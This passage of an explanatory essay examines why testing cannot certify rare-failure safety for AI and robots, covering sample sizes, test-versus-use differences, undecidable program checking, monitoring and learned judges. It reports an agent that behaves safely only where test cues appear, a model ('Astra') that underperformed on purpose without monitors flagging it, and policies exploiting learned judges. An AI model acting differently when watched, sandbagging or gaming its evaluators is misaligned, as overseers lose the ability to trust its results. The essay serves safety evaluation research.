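For a rate of one in a million, n is about 3 million trips. A single robot making 20-minute trips around the clock would need 114 years to complete them, and a hundred robots would need about 14 months. If one injury occurs during testing, the number of trips required rises to about 4.7 million.

The trips also have to be independent. If the company simulates 3,000 street scenes 1,000 times each, and the scene largely determines the outcome, the 3 million runs contain little more information than 3,000. They would exclude only injury rates above about one in 1,000. The trips have to be representative, since 3 million trips in dry weather provide little information about driving on ice. Finally, somebody has to notice the injuries, and if one in five goes unnoticed, the company needs 3.75 million apparently clean trips.

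A failure rate of one in a million may still be too high, because a language model that answers a billion requests a day would fail about 1,000 times a day.

### Guardrails in every test

Repeating the same tests can't distinguish two policies that behave identically in all of them. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) illustrates this with simulated agents that must cross a bridge over lava to reach a goal. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails around the bridge, but only half of the layouts in use do. One agent always avoids the lava. Another minimizes its steps and follows the safe path only where it sees guardrails.

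| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes shortcuts without guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

Each figure comes from 100,000 runs. For the second agent, the usual statistical bound on the test results would put the failure rate below about 0.014% with 95% confidence, but its failure rate in use is more than 3,000 times that bound. Five runs drawn from the layouts in use would have had a 96% chance of revealing the problem.

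Santos-Grueiro's theorem assumes that the tester sees only a finite set of situations, that policies can respond to features that differ between testing and use, and that at least two policies agree in every tested situation but differ elsewhere. No test limited to those situations can then determine which of these policies the system follows. The third assumption contains most of the conclusion, so the proof is short. The theorem is mainly useful for showing what a tester would have to change, such as the range of situations or the information available about the policy.

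Whether the limit matters also depends on the claim. A company can estimate how often its robot fails on a particular set of routes by testing it on a fair sample of them, without identifying the robot's aim. The company needs to know more about the aim or how the policy works to predict what the robot will do somewhere new.

Making tests resemble real use reduces the possible difference in behaviour. Let I be the mutual information between what the agent observes and whether it is in a test or in use, which is zero if the observations are equally likely in both. Santos-Grueiro shows that the probability of any outcome can differ between the two by at most

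√(2I)

with I measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. For the guardrails, I is about 0.22, which allows a gap of up to 66 percentage points. The actual gap was 48. If I were 0.005, the gap could be at most 10 points. But to keep it below one in a million, I would have to be below 0.0000000000005, which nobody could check in practice. Realistic tests are therefore a good defence against large changes in behaviour and a poor one against rare disasters.

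Santos-Grueiro tested whether training favours simple policies that behave the same way everywhere. The study fine-tuned a small language model on about 1,500 examples to choose between two harmless labels according to the wording of its instructions. The model chose correctly on every new prompt, but when the instructions were reworded, it did so in only 15.9% of cases. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a policy whose behaviour varies with context when the examples require it, but not how often this happens when they don't. Astra's gap is better evidence on that question because it appeared during training that was presumably not meant to produce it.

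### A known rule that no checker can always apply

So far, the tester has lacked information about the policy. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies a checker that has the rule, the program's code and no time limit. Even such a checker cannot correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program will ever perform a forbidden action.

A program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and perform the forbidden action if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so proving it safe would prove the conjecture. More generally, a program can run any computation and perform the forbidden action only when the computation ends. A checker that was always right could therefore determine which computations end, but Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this for all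 of them.

Running a program long enough will reveal any violation of a rule such as "never do this", but no method can certify every program that complies. A rule that the program must eventually answer every request is even harder to check, because a finite number of tests can prove neither violation nor compliance. An unanswered request may still get an answer later, and a program that has answered a thousand requests may never answer the next one.

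A time limit makes the question decidable, since the checker can run the program in isolation until the limit. But Pérez-Acle proves that for some programs, any checker that is always right must take about as long as running the program would. Faster checkers must sometimes be wrong or return no answer.

Checkers that sometimes give no verdict can still be very useful. A sound partial checker approves a program only when it has a proof of safety, so it never approves an unsafe program, but it rejects some safe ones. The verifier for eBPF, which lets users add small programs to an operating system's core, works this way, as does α,β-CROWN. Such a checker is good enough if it approves all the programs its users need.

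Hard cases also seem rare among programs that nobody designed to be hard. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, and 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, which had 24 instructions, watching the first 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones. Watching 32 steps missed 0.2%, and watching 128 missed none. But random programs are no more like trained policies than programs built to defeat a checker are.

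The theorem doesn't apply to a policy network that does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each decision. Checking one decision of such a network is possible in principle, though NP-hard. The theorem is more relevant to agents that write and run their own programs, as current language models do.

### The claims of *The Alignment Trap*

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) concludes that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. Developers use machine learning because nobody can list every rule for acting well in the real world. Yao argues that making a model safe would take examples covering every rule, and that choosing those examples would require the same list. The paper also gives five mathematical arguments for the impossibility.

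| Claim | Policies it concerns | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Safe policies have zero volume among all possible network weights | Arbitrary | A tiny change in the weights can always make a safe policy unsafe |
| Checking a policy is coNP-complete | Arbitrary | The checker must handle every policy the network could represent |
| Training can't include enough rare disasters | Trained | Examples come only from random real-world experience |
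| Safety rules don't fit into a network | Both | The rules are numerous and can't be compressed |
| Training for capability makes a model less safe | Trained | The two goals generally pull the weights in opposite directions |

Zero volume means that randomly chosen weights would have no chance of being safe, but in the paper's own experiment, 186 of 50,000 random linear policies (0.372%) met its safety threshold. The assumption about tiny changes is also false in general. If a controller keeps a robot's speed at least 0.1 metres per second below the limit for every input in a bounded range, small enough changes to the controller's weights still keep the speed below the limit, so a whole region around the original weights is safe.

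Training doesn't choose weights at random. A network with random weights would almost never write grammatical English, but training regularly produces networks that do.

A related argument relies on counting possible behaviours. With four yes-or-no inputs, there are 16 possible situations and 65,536 ways of answering yes or no across all of them. If only one of these behaviours is safe, the safe proportion is 1 in 65,536, but if safety requires a particular answer in only one situation, half of them are safe. The proportion therefore depends almost entirely on how much of the behaviour the safety rule determines.

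The claim about checking is more solid. No known method quickly solves every instance of a coNP-complete problem, such as showing that a logical formula is true for all values of its variables. But like the NP-hardness of verifying ReLU networks, this concerns the worst case. Yao replies that the worst case is the right one to consider, because a capable system will search for unusual situations where it can cause harm. That is a good reason to check a policy on every input, but it doesn't show that the policy is among the hardest to check.

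Yao points out that a learner needs about a million random experiences to see a one-in-a-million disaster once, which resembles the calculation for 3 million trips. However, engineers can stage dangerous situations in a simulator and write down some rules without waiting for anyone to get hurt. Yao also calculates that a system making 1,000 decisions a second would fail every 11.6 days if it failed once in a billion decisions. At the same speed, a simulator would take about 35 days to make the 3 billion decisions needed to exclude that rate. The difficulty would be making the simulated decisions representative and judging them correctly.

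The claim about storage compares the information in all safety rules with the capacity of a network, but the proof sketch gives no figure for either. A policy can also be safe without storing every rule if it stops or asks for help in uncertain cases, though this makes it less useful.

Whether training for capability reduces safety is an empirical question. Astra's growing gap shows that reinforcement learning can introduce a new problem. But in Safe RLHF, three rounds of training greatly reduced the share of harmful responses and improved helpfulness. The two goals evidently conflict in some cases, but Yao's argument depends on a much stronger claim.

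The argument about listing rules has a similar weakness, because it would apply equally to grammar or to recognising faces, which models learn from examples without a complete list of rules. They usually generalise well, but sometimes badly. Examples alone can't guarantee correct behaviour on every input, so a developer needs some other kind of evidence or has to accept a limited guarantee.

### Structure, internal access and monitoring

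Knowing something about how failures arise can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose the delivery robot can injure somebody only when a person steps out in front of it, which happens on one trip in 10,000. An overall rate of one injury per million trips then means that the robot injures someone in 1% of these encounters. About 300 staged encounters without an injury are enough to exclude a higher rate, instead of 3 million trips. But the company has to know how often people step out, stage the encounters realistically, and be right that injuries don't happen in other ways.

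Restricting the policy helps in a similar way. Santos-Grueiro notes that tests might identify a policy if it had to be linear or could not represent context. The two questions about water in the short test worked because the agent had to maximise a weighted sum of two features. A programming language without unlimited loops can make every program written in it checkable. General-purpose models are useful partly because they lack such restrictions, so developers can more easily restrict a small component, such as the controller that keeps a robot near its planned path.

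Testers with internal access can distinguish policies that act alike. The agent that depends on guardrails must compute whether they are present, and a tester who can see its internal activations might find that computation. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that current interpretability tools are reliable enough for a guarantee. In the Astra case, the model's written reasoning linked the gap to ethical doubt, a link the finished code could not have shown. Yet in most of the sessions that first worried staff, the reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's automatic monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

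Monitoring a model after release solves much of the problem of finding representative samples, because it samples real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release, and that monitoring covers most internal and external use.

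If the delivery company ran 1,000 robots, each making 30 trips a day, it would reach 3 million trips in 100 days. But if the true injury rate were one per 100,000 trips, the company would learn this from about 30 injuries. Monitoring therefore best suits failures that someone can stop in time or put right afterwards. The company also has to restart the count after a software update, unless it can show that the update doesn't affect safety.

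### Human judges and learned ones

At five seconds per trip, one person would need 174 days without a break to judge 3 million trips, so a company would probably use a learned judge for most of them. Wan and colleagues compare about 150 ways of judging robots by their availability (how cheap, early and frequent the verdicts are) and their credibility (how strongly a high score indicates that the robot did the task). Across the survey, credibility falls as availability rises.

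Learned judges make mistakes that people rarely would, although people can be inconsistent. In one study in the survey, leading AI models used as judges counted a failed attempt to open a drawer as a success. In another, a learned judge's accuracy differed by eight points between real recordings and model-generated videos because of artefacts in the generated videos.

Researchers usually test a learned judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. Wan and colleagues point out that a single agreement rate leaves out the kind of run, the margin of error, and whether the judge or the person was wrong when they disagreed. If a judge agrees with people on 90 of 100 clips, its true agreement rate could plausibly be from 83% to 94%. The rate also combines false passes with false fails, which have very different consequences for safety.

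A judge's errors matter more when developers use it to train a policy. Wan and colleagues propose scoring the policy before and after training with a panel of judges not used in training. If the training judge's score rises by 0.30 and the panel's by 0.06, only a fifth of the improvement appears in the panel's scores. As with ensembles of reward models, a panel can't reveal an error that all its members share. The survey found no shared benchmark that measures how easily a policy can exploit different robot judges.

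The judge's errors also limit what a large number of tests can show. Suppose a learned judge finds no injuries in 3 million trips, and people who recheck a random 3,000 of them also find none. The recheck shows only that the judge missed injuries on fewer than about 0.1% of trips, which could still be thousands. Testing the judge on recordings of staged injuries would be more informative. If it recognises all of 59 independent examples, it probably catches at least 95% of such cases, and the company needs only slightly more than 3 million clean trips. This works if real injuries look like the staged ones.

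### What current benchmarks leave out

Human judgments also depend on how easily the judges can check a system's work. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) audited ten well-known language-model benchmarks and an eleventh that tests automatic judges. Two trained coders scored each benchmark on eight properties, including whether it measures how well a model asks for missing information or remembers facts about the user.

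None of the eleven benchmarks tests whether a response helps the user check it, for example by citing evidence or pointing out uncertainty. Only τ-bench even partly tests whether users can control how the model reaches its answer. The four benchmarks that focus on interaction mostly measure different things, so a good score on one is little evidence of how a model would do on the others.

The audit covers what the benchmarks score, not how models behave, so a model may support checking well without getting credit for it. The benchmarks were also chosen for relevance, not at random. Even if a random sample of eleven had included none that measure how well models support checking, that result would be compatible with almost a quarter of all benchmarks measuring it.

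Most of these benchmarks test a model's responses under fixed conditions, while people use it with particular instructions, tools and sources of information. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of two medical services built on the same model. One passes on the model's first answer to a question about drug interactions, and the other makes the model ask about allergies and current medication first. The second service is probably much safer, but a test of the model alone can't show the difference.

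They also compared three leading models under four sets of instructions, using 180 transcripts. Instructions to help users check the answers raised one model's score on this property to the maximum but had no measurable effect on another's. A developer who switches models therefore can't assume that the old instructions will still work. New instructions can also change the same model's behaviour, as the extra instruction that widened Astra's gap did, so changing either the model or the instructions calls for new tests of the whole system.
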